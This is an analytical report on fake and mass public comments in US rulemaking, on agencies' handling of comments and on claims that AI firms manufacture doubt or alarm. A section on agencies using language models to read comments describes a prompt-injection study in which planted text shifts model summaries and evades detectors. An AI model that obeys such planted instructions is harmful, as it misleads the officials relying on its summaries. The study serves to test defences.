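In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging them for faster delivery. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments, a record. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated and reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

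*New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021), an Associated Press story, breaks down the fake comments by source. More than 8.5 million came from a campaign to repeal the net neutrality rules by Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast. Another 7.7 million came from a 19-year-old student in California who wanted to keep the rules. A further 1.6 million also supported the rules, but investigators could not identify their source. Slightly more than half of the fake comments therefore supported net neutrality.

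Some accounts give a lower total. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* reports that the attorney general found 9.3 million comments under false identities. That is the sum of the 7.7 million and the 1.6 million, so it apparently leaves out the industry's campaign.

The student used software to submit comments under computer-generated names and addresses, while the industry's fake comments used the names of real people. Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on its campaign, about 50 cents for each fake comment. In internal documents, it described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

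The money passed through consultants to lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. These companies were supposed to attract people to a website with gift cards and prize draws, and ask them to join the campaign. According to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC’s Net Neutrality* (2021), nearly all of the companies made up the responses instead.

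BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes how Broadband for America used a political consultancy, which brought in a second firm, which then turned to LCX Digital, a small advertising business in California. LCX claimed that its advertisements had persuaded 1.5 million people to comment. In fact, it had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from records stolen by hackers and posted online in 2016, and had taken most of the rest from a list it had supplied for an earlier FCC proceeding.

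The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law, though she said the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. With so many firms in between, a client can easily avoid finding out. The penalties fell on six of the firms, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported:

| Firm | Fake comments it supplied | Payment | Payment per fake comment |
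|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, React2Media and Opt-Intelligence (2021) | about 5.4 million | over $4.4 million | about 80 cents |
| LCX (2023) | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 33 cents |
| Lead ID (2023) | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2 cents |
| Ifficient (2023) | over 840,000 | $85,000 | 10 cents |

Ifficient was an intermediary that passed on responses from other lead generators, so the rows may overlap. The last column also overstates the penalties, because several firms had faked comments or signatures for other clients too. LCX, for example, fabricated the responses behind about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the bureau that manages offshore energy. Across their other campaigns, the lead generators produced more than 1 million fake comments on federal rules and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to federal and state officials.

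The docket contained many signs of fake comments. Only about 6% of the comments were unique, and about a third came from temporary or disposable email domains. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 arrived in the same second. The FCC had few safeguards against automated submissions, and it voted for repeal in December 2017 even though lawmakers had already raised concerns about fakes. BuzzFeed News published its own investigation in 2019, and the attorney general's report came out more than three years after the vote.

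### Emails to California's air regulators

Government Technology used the phrase "AI-generated comments" in its headline about the 20,000 CiviClick messages to the Los Angeles region's air regulator, but the article said it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied that the company used AI to write the messages, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools to personalise them. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that a campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, was highly skeptical of the denial.

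Whether the people named on the messages agreed to send them matters more than whether AI wrote them. LCX needed only a stolen list of names to fake comments in 2017, and a language model could just as easily help a real resident write out her objections.

Clevinger said that the campaign had contacted more than half a million people from the company's database. If every message came from a different person, about one in 25 of those people responded. But staff at the regulator found some of the emails odd. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, although a platform that sends messages for its users might do that legitimately.

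Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the Common Sense Coalition used the platform Speak4 to email the board of the regional air regulator, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). Ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle they had not sent the emails. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the named constituents had not written them. CiviClick helped produce that campaign too.

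Ohio officials have received apparently fake comments that attack clean energy and promote fossil fuels. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026) reports that regulators there have done little about them.

All of these campaigns favoured gas or other fossil fuels, and environmental reporters and campaigners have done much to expose them. These groups have less reason to examine emails that support clean energy. The student's 7.7 million comments in 2017 show that people on any side can fake public support.

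### What five replies can prove

The Los Angeles regulator had to write to 172 of the people named on its emails to get five replies, three of them denials.

Three denials in five replies is 60%, which would mean about 12,000 false messages out of 20,000. But with only five replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 95%, or 3,000 to 19,000 false messages. If only 15% of the messages were false, three or more denials among five replies would occur by chance about once in 40 tries. If 95% were false, three or fewer denials would be about as rare.

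Even that wide range is valid only if the five people who replied were typical of the 172, and they may not have been. People angry that a stranger had used their names may have been more likely to reply than people who had sent the messages themselves and saw no reason to answer. If 20% of the 172 messages were false, and people whose names had been misused were six times as likely to reply as genuine senders, the expected result from five replies would be three denials and two confirmations, which is what the regulator got.

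The error could also be in the opposite direction. An invented person never replies, and a real one may take the agency's email for a scam. If 80% of the messages were false, genuine senders would need to be only 2.7 times as likely to reply as the others to produce the same result. Some denials may be mistaken, since a person who clicked through a form in a few seconds may not remember it.

About 100 replies would reduce the margin of sampling error to roughly ten percentage points. At the same reply rate, the regulator would have to contact about 3,400 people to get that many. Telephoning would probably work better than writing to more people, because it would also reach some of those who ignore emails. The ten denials in the Bay Area are even weaker evidence of the share of false messages there unless one knows how many people the newspaper tried to reach.

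### The counter that anyone could inflate

Until September 2026, a person could make a federal proposal look controversial by inflating its public comment count, even without a list of names. The comment form on Regulations.gov asked anyone who attached a file whether it contained comments from more than one person, since an organisation might submit a petition with thousands of signatures. The site added whatever number the filer entered to the public count without checking it.

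Marcum and Haddad tested this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. They published the flaw in July 2026. By comparing archived copies of the site's code, they later worked out that the General Services Administration, which runs the site, had removed the question on 4 September.

The site still shows the old totals for the land proposal, 1,037,743 comments received and 4,477 posted, so the test left a false number on a live federal docket.

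To find out whether anyone else had used the flaw, Marcum and Haddad took a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025. For most, the numbers of comments received and posted were close. A maintenance order for one Airbus model, the kind of notice that usually draws a handful of comments, showed 656,575 received and four posted. A Copyright Office rule about paying royalties online showed 91,510 received and none posted. They could not prove that anyone had inflated these counts but could think of no other explanation. These rules are so obscure that a prank or a typing error seems more likely than a campaign.

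A large gap between comments received and comments posted can also have an innocent cause. The EPA often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. Its rule on which waters federal law protects, whose comment period closed after the fix, is listed with 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted, including 47 entries that each represent a mass campaign.

### How common fake comments are

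Nobody has measured what share of comments on US rules is fake. The available figures measure how many comments agencies publish, or how much of the comments' text reads as if AI wrote it.

Marcum and Paine counted published comments, which the flaw in the counter did not affect. In November 2026 they analysed 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov, containing 19.77 million comments. Agencies published an average of about 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Some of the early growth came from agencies moving their dockets onto the site, but the later growth did not come from agencies opening more dockets. A few proposals attract very large organised responses, and this now happens more often.

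The data leave out the FCC, which runs its own comment system. Its net neutrality docket alone drew more comments than were published across all 62,432 dockets in the data. Comment volume also doesn't show whether the comments are authentic, because a hundred thousand people may care enough about the census to comment.

The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, used the detection tool Pangram to look for AI-written text in all 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings, on telephone networks and satellites. *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that the tool classed 131 (91%) as entirely human and only two as entirely AI-generated. Claude, an AI model, wrote the post announcing the result, using the researchers' prompts and data.

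These technical proceedings drew comments mainly from companies and interest groups, so a flood of comments was unlikely there. The institute acknowledges this, and also that the tool can miss AI text or flag text that a person only edited with AI. If the tool wrongly flagged one human comment in 100, it would flag one or two of the 144 even if people had written them all. At the same error rate, it would wrongly flag up to 200 of 20,000 emails.

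Even an accurate AI detector may not distinguish deceptive comments from honest ones. In a filing by Embratel, a Brazilian satellite company, the opening sections on foreign ownership and licence conditions looked human-written, while several later, more routine sections looked AI-generated. Embratel's lawyers probably used AI to help draft a document that the company stands behind, which is no more deceptive than using a template. A detector would also probably have missed most of the fake comments of 2017, which predate ChatGPT.

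The larger effect of AI may be to remove the clues that exposed earlier fake comments. Simple software can group identical letters, but a language model can word each one differently. CiviClick's website advertises custom letters as an alternative to form letters. Mark Febrizio, a policy analyst at George Washington University, used ChatGPT to write what he called a "convincing" comment on a Labor Department proposal. His colleague Bridget Dooling told Nextgov/FCW that millions of unique and substantive comments could strain an agency's staff.

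The campaigns described above concerned smoking, energy and internet access, not AI policy. That is only weak evidence that AI dockets are free of fakes, because the net neutrality fraud took years to document and investigators needed internal records to trace it. Lead generators also work for many clients, and one could sell invented supporters to an AI developer or to a group that wants AI restricted. Without internal records, researchers could start checking an AI docket by looking for bursts of comments submitted in the same second and by telephoning a few hundred of the people named on the comments.

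## What agencies do with the comments they receive

An agency has to consider the comments it receives, but it doesn't have to count them or do what most commenters want. Courts expect it to answer the significant arguments when it publishes a final rule. If 100,000 people send the same letter with one objection, the agency has one objection to answer, whereas a single trade association letter with five well-supported objections gives it five. A court could strike down the rule if the agency ignores one of those five.

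Copies therefore add almost nothing to an agency's legal burden, but a language model could add a great deal because it can write thousands of different arguments as easily as thousands of copies. *Tax Regulations* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, reports that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) officials say they must consider and address every unique comment, whether or not AI wrote it. GAO also heard concerns that some people file comments to prepare for a lawsuit rather than to improve the rule.

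### Whether volume changes rules

Much of the research on whether the number of comments matters concerns the EPA. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* reports that Steve Balla and three colleagues studied mass comment campaigns there and found little measurable influence on final rules. The paper also summarises Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues, however, found that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content, and that businesses have disproportionate influence.

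*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examines individual requirements, such as an emissions limit or a reporting deadline, instead of whole rules. A long proposal can contain hundreds of requirements, and a commenter usually wants to change only a few. Fan and Yao used a language model to extract 12,243 requirements from 29 EPA proposals and match each one with the comments that discussed it. They then compared the proposed wording with the final wording.

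The EPA revised 69.0% of the 168 requirements that at least five commenters had discussed, and 51.5% of the others. But a contentious proposal may attract more comments and also change more for unrelated reasons. Within the same proposal, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for heavily discussed requirements as for the others (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87), so comments may have had no effect.

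Whether commenters supported or opposed a requirement also made no clear difference to whether the agency revised it. The agency revised 62.3% of the requirements that someone had opposed and 68.3% of those that someone had supported, a gap that chance could explain. If the agency had been counting votes, it should have revised the opposed requirements more often. The comparison is rough because some requirements had both supporters and opponents.

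About a third of the matched comments were near-identical form letters. When Fan and Yao counted each set as a single comment, the link between comments and revisions was no weaker, so the form letters do not seem to have produced it.

By Fan and Yao's figures, at least 89% of the requirements that the EPA revised had no matching comment. Missing data probably explains some of this. More than half of the comments the EPA received consisted only of an attached file, a format that many organisations use, and Fan and Yao recovered only a sample of these files. They also counted small changes of wording as revisions. Even so, most of the revisions probably had other causes, such as White House review, lawsuits and the agency's own second thoughts.

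### How flooding can still work

Large numbers of comments take up staff time even if they contain no new arguments. The IRS has 44,821 posted comments on a 2023 proposal about digital assets and 29,989 on one about a tax credit for clean hydrogen. At two minutes each, the digital asset comments alone would take one person about 37 working weeks. Officials told GAO that the volume did not substantially delay either rule because they had enough staff at the time. An agency with fewer staff would have to finish late or skim, and by skimming it might miss an argument that a court would expect it to answer.

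Reporters count comments even though agencies don't have to, and they used the inflated total for the federal grants proposal. Marcum and Haddad found that soon after closing that loophole, the General Services Administration also relabelled the public count on Regulations.gov and rewrote its description.

A large number of comments can also give political cover to an official who has already decided, which was an explicit aim of the broadband industry's campaign in 2017. People who lose at an agency can take their numbers to elected politicians, who have strong reasons to pay attention to them. The IRS finished its digital asset rules in 2024 despite the large number of comments, but in 2025 Congress and the president cancelled the part issued in December 2024. There is no evidence that the comments caused the cancellation.

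### The evidence in AI dockets

Businesses could also try to influence an agency through the quality of what they send. The law professor Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the advantage that well-resourced participants gain by submitting large volumes of technical information. If AI companies were doing this through public comments, we would expect their comments to contain more evidence than other commenters' do.

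*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, published in November 2026, tested this on 40 dockets from ten federal agencies, including both proposed rules and requests for information. The researchers chose dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. Of the 13,698 comments on these dockets, they removed 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, and then files without readable text and duplicates from mass campaigns. In one such campaign, about copyright, two copies of the letter differed almost only in that one sender was an animation artist and the other owned a small business.

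That left 2,664 comments. A language model extracted the citations from them, and the team then compared how many sources different kinds of commenters cited in comments of the same length.

| Commenter | All citations, relative to business | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
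| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites, and a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited far more law than businesses did. Firms may be leaving legal arguments to their associations. An asterisk marks a difference from business comments that could be due to chance.

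Preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research. The share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society organisations, but the differences disappeared once the team allowed for comment length and the habits of particular organisations. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

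The team also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study did so at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of all the self-citations. Those 38 came from every sector except government: 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. This differed from earlier research on public health consultations, which had led the team to expect that industry would cite its own evidence more than others did. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' citations of their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

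The study therefore found little support for information capture through comments alone. Businesses sent agencies less evidence than almost everyone else, which the team found hard to reconcile with industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

The study has important gaps, most of which the team acknowledges. It did not record why a commenter cited a source, so a citation that attacks a paper counts the same as one that relies on it. More than half of the citations were to websites, which could be anything from a company's technical report to a blog post. The team also could not measure the citations' effects, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation.

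Counting citations may also be a poor way to detect information capture by AI developers. Much of a developer's advantage comes from unpublished information, such as the results of its internal tests. A developer that describes those results in a comment has no public source to cite, so the comment will look thin on evidence even though it contains information that nobody else can check. The team also left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions.

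### When a language model reads the comments

If AI makes comments easy to write, agencies will be tempted to use it to read them. GAO used a language model to sort the public's suggestions for new tax guidance into five themes. As of January 2026, the IRS had no such tool for comments on its rules. Other offices had discussed building one, and IRS lawyers said they would first have to assess whether it met the requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act.

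A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. A commenter can exploit this by planting text that the model treats as an instruction, an attack security researchers call prompt injection.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested the technique on summaries of political opinions. The opinions came from a 2023 experiment in which small groups in the UK gave their views on policy questions. Gudiño-Rosero had several language models summarize each group's consensus, then replaced one person's opinion with text designed to steer the model and ran it again. The analysis covered only cases where the model had represented the majority correctly before the attack.

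In the model used to test defences, a single planted text changed the summary's position in 57.9% of cases. Evenly divided groups were the most vulnerable. Across attacks that pushed for agreement, 79.2% of undecided summaries switched to agreeing.

The defence had three layers. A detector found and deleted planted text, which reduced the share of changed summaries to 47.7%. It caught more than 99% of the planted texts and deleted no genuine opinions, so most of the remaining errors probably came from the model's difficulty in working out what the majority thought. Converting each opinion into a position and a few bullet points cut the share to 41.6%, and training the model to tally the positions before writing cut it to 20.2%. However, the defence also changed the position of about 15% of summaries when nobody had planted anything.

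These percentages would not carry over directly to a federal docket, since the experiments used small models, groups of about five people and fairly simple attacks. A stronger model might resist manipulation better, but a determined attacker might also devise better attacks, and Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector and write text that evades it.

The tested defence is also poorly suited to rulemaking because it was meant to preserve the majority view, while an agency needs to find every significant argument, even one made by a single person. Someone could plant text that makes the model leave out an opponent's best point. The totals for and against would still look right, and staff would not know they had missed an argument until somebody sued. Agencies could reduce this risk by using a model only to group similar comments, and by having staff read the originals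 of long or unusual comments and a random sample of the rest.

### What agencies and Congress have done

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued recommendations on mass comments in 2021. According to GAO's summary of them, agencies can use software to find duplicates, post a single example of identical comments or report how many there were, and flag computer-generated comments. The recommendations predate widespread public access to AI writing tools, and the IRS says it cannot tell which comments AI helped to write. The IRS has software for finding near-duplicates but has used it on only about five proposals, partly because officials sometimes find it quicker to do the work by hand.

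GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury, which oversees the IRS, refused, saying that its guidelines reflected extensive experience and were deliberately flexible. GAO replied that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments. The Treasury has a point, since its legal duty is the same however many comments arrive. But an agency would do better to write its policy before large numbers of comments arrive, because writing it then will look like an attempt to silence one side.

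Congress is considering a bill that would require every agency to have such a policy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), which Representative Clay Higgins introduced in July, would make agencies label mass comments and verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. GAO would report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are.

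Higgins's original text would also have let agencies post one sample of a mass comment, with a label giving the number of similar ones. That would make a docket easier to read, but people could no longer search it for comments that others had filed in their names. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, offered a replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which drops that option but keeps the human check and the labels.

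The committee approved the amended bill by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July 2026. Legis1 reports that Republicans cast all the votes in favour and Democrats all the votes against. In August, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) still listed the committee vote as the latest action, so the bill was still far from becoming law.

The human check would do less than its sponsor seems to want. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins complained of identical comments from "false profiles". The check might have stopped the student who flooded the net neutrality docket, but a person who types a comment under someone else's name would still pass. It could also hinder advocacy platforms that submit comments in bulk for real people who have agreed to them, unless the White House budget office, which would write the guidance, allowed for them.

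### Identity checks and anonymity

An agency could go further and ask commenters to prove who they are. Regulations.gov currently accepts anonymous comments, and there are good reasons to keep allowing them. An engineer who knows that her company's safety claims are false may write only if her employer can't find out. Other people have no suitable identification, or are afraid to show it to the government. The agency can also judge most arguments on their merits, without knowing who made them. An identity check is more useful when someone reports a personal experience that the agency cannot confirm, such as an injury.

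Officials can test such accounts at hearings by asking questions. At an IRS hearing that GAO attended in July 2025, one speaker's answers helped the IRS's technical reviewer understand the speaker's concerns. The IRS lets people take part remotely only by telephone, and the Treasury rejected GAO's recommendation to improve remote access, citing security and cost.

Identity matters most for the totals, because a count of supporters is useless if the supporters are invented. An agency could keep accepting anonymous comments and publish two counts, one of comments whose named senders confirmed them by replying to a message, and one of all other comments. The confirmed count would be too low, since many genuine commenters would ignore the message, and someone who controlled thousands of email accounts could still inflate it. But that would take much more work than typing a number into a form,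 and people whose names were misused could find out while the docket was still open.

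## Whether AI companies manufacture doubt or alarm

Confirming who sent a comment does not show whether the sender believes it. Critics accuse AI companies of bad faith. Some say the companies play down the harm their products do, as cigarette makers did. Others say that some companies, above all Anthropic, exaggerate the dangers of AI to win rules that suit them. Both could be true, since a company might play down the harm it causes today and exaggerate the harm it might cause later.

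### A test drawn from tobacco and oil

Four kinds of evidence made the older cases convincing. Memos showed what the companies' own scientists had privately told them. The companies' public statements, in advertisements and testimony, contradicted those memos. Records of events such as the tobacco executives' 1953 meeting in New York showed that companies coordinated. Evidence of concealed funding showed that the companies had made their arguments appear to come from someone else.

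The strongest evidence that a company manufactured doubt is that it privately knew of a danger and publicly said otherwise, because this suggests that somebody meant to mislead. Coordination and hidden funding are weaker evidence, since all trade associations coordinate and sincere campaigners sometimes hide their donors. Executives manufacture alarm if they privately think a danger is small and publicly call it large. Executives who say what they believe may still be wrong about the danger.

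### "Evidence-based policy" as a way to delay

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demands for more evidence can delay AI regulation as they once delayed action on smoking. They print three quotations with the subject blanked out and invite readers to guess who was speaking. The quotations are hard to tell apart, though they come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter against SB 1047 by the California congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and others.

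The resemblance proves less than it seems to, because waiting for more evidence is reasonable unless enough evidence already exists. There was enough evidence on smoking by 1965, but in 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI models would cause mass casualties.

The critics' complaint about disclosure is stronger. In 2024 seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should have strong evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. Five of them had business ties that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as World Labs and Databricks. A note added that October said several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Officials should have been told about these ties, although nobody has shown that a company paid for the article or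 shaped it.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell also distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, such as requirements to register models or report incidents. Ignorance about a risk can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence at fairly low cost. Critics fear that such reports will lead to harsher regulation. The three reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers.

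Their distinction suggests judging the sincerity of people who ask for evidence by whether they also support rules that would produce it. Many of the seventeen do. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), most of the same researchers wrote that policy must help to generate evidence as well as follow it. Lofgren partly passes this test, because she supported the bill's protection for whistleblowers in a letter to its author, Scott Wiener, published in August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also complained that the bill neglected harms with ample evidence behind them, such as discrimination, which someone trying to stop all regulation would not stress.

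The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) does worse on this check. Its partner Martin Casado argued in December 2024 that governments should wait until they understood the marginal risks of AI. A few months earlier, the firm had fought SB 1047, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and hire auditors. The firm had other objections to the bill, including the cost to startups, so its opposition does not prove bad faith. Still, businesses in general have called for evidence-based policy while citing less evidence than almost anyone else in federal AI dockets.

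### What 100 news articles can show

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to document industry influence on AI policy. Regulatory capture means that regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. The paper lists 27 mechanisms that can lead to it, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "speculative studies", and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Among the specific mechanisms, disregard for existing laws made up 17% and contentious interpretation of those laws 14%. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

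Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum, and the team drew the other 75 from Reuters coverage around AI summits and the EU's negotiations on its AI Act between 2023 and 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the shared articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. How often a tactic appears in the results therefore depends heavily on who picked the articles.

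Two people coded each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Exact agreement is hard to reach with 27 options, and the coders then discussed each disagreement until they agreed on a final list or dropped the label. But another pair of coders might well have reached a different total.

Coding news articles can show which tactics reporters have described, who used them, and with what justification. It cannot show whether a tactic changed a law, or how common it is, because journalists don't report most meetings. Birhane and colleagues say that they measured neither the extent of capture nor its causes, and one of the team, Zeerak Talat, repeated in Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of ‘Big Tobacco and Big Pharma’* (2026) that they could not draw a causal link. Their call to treat capture as an "emergency"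 goes further than their data support.

The more serious gap for the four-part test is that none of this shows what companies privately believed. An executive who says that regulation stifles innovation may believe it or know it is false, and the coders would record the same justification either way. The list also has no entry for exaggerating a danger to win favourable rules, so the study can't help anyone compare doubt with alarm. The team disclosed its funders, mostly philanthropic foundations.

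### The charge of manufactured alarm

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the opposite accusation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinises automated decision-making. He argues that AI executives draw attention to future catastrophe to make present harms look small and their companies look like the only ones able to control the AI they build.

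His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of the executives observed it. EU lawmakers were then negotiating the AI Act to address documented problems such as discrimination. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter about the risk of extinction. In September the president of the European Commission repeated the letter's words, then praised voluntary rules that the industry had designed in the United States. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken the Act.

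That sequence fits a deliberate diversion, but it also fits a simpler explanation. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and worried many people, including scientists with no company to protect. An executive who ignored the moratorium may have been insincere, or may have expected rivals to carry on without him. The final Act also placed duties on the makers of the most advanced models, so they did not escape regulation despite the warnings. Kayser-Bril concedes that the executives probably did not agree on the strategy at a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

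In the United States the accusation has centred on Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed it for a "regulatory frenzy" in the states that he said was hurting startups.

Anthropic's chief executive replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

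The exemption is a good answer to concerns about startups but a weaker one to concerns about large rivals, especially those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict such models. Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of protecting its own closed models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban. He has since said he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models but address their particular risks. Even if he is sincere, such rules could burden open-weight developers more than Anthropic.

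The nearest thing to private knowledge in this dispute is a rumour. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense", and that Sacks noticed Amodei had not denied it himself. Even if the rumour were true, it would show that Amodei is ambitious, not that he privately doubts AI is dangerous, since someone who expects AI to take over the economy has good reason to fear it.

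Philanthropic funders can be suspected of similar bias. A foundation that believes in a danger will tend to support researchers who share that belief, much as drug companies supported cardiologists whose methods suited them. This can make the research lean towards alarm even if everyone involved is honest.

### The fight over SB 1047

Anyone can compare what people said about SB 1047 with the text of the bill, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, publish a redacted safety plan, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut the models down. Fortune (2024) reported that the state Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, four months before Newsom's veto.

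Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) compares four of the opponents' claims with the text:

| What opponents said | What the bill said |
|---|---|
| Developers would have to prove or guarantee that a model could not cause catastrophe | They needed "reasonable assurance", which did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty"; the final version required "reasonable care" |
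| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Perjury requires a statement the speaker knows is false; the final version replaced it with civil liability |
| The shutdown rule would kill open-source AI | The wording was ambiguous until the final version limited the rule to models that the developer controls |
| The bill would directly burden startups and academics | It applied only above high thresholds of computing power and cost |

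The clearest falsehood is a16z's claim, quoted in Lovely's *Lies and deception*, that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. The bill's text at the time explicitly said otherwise. The startup incubator Y Combinator promoted the claim that developers could go to jail simply for failing to foresee misuse.

a16z (2024) defended itself in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. It accepted that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but argued that executives who had to swear to vague predictions would still fear prosecution. That is a reasonable worry, and a much milder claim than Y Combinator's. The firm also said the bill covered fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, whatever it cost. The version it cited did set a threshold for fine-tuning in computing power and not in dollars. But by the firm's own count, at least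 three models in the world had used that much computing power, so few startups could have reached it soon. The firm expected the number to grow quickly, which was a fair objection to a fixed threshold, and the final version added a minimum cost of $10 million.

Brookings thinks the claim about certainty probably helped remove "reasonable assurance" from the bill. The most important amendment came from Anthropic, which asked that the attorney general be able to sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. A company that wanted harsh rules to crush its rivals would be unlikely to have made that request, though one seeking mild rules for itself might have.

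Under the four-part test, the opponents made public statements that contradicted a document they had read or could have read. They coordinated openly, and a16z's letter disclosed the firm's investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Brookings did not check the supporters' claims the same way, so its comparison can't show which side was less accurate.

### A laboratory test of the bioweapons warning

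Warnings that chatbots could help novices make biological weapons are easier to test than most. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in the summer of 2025, soon after Anthropic added its precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The trial included models from the same family, with the safety filters off.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers registered the trial in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

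Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the team later pooled all the tasks, it estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

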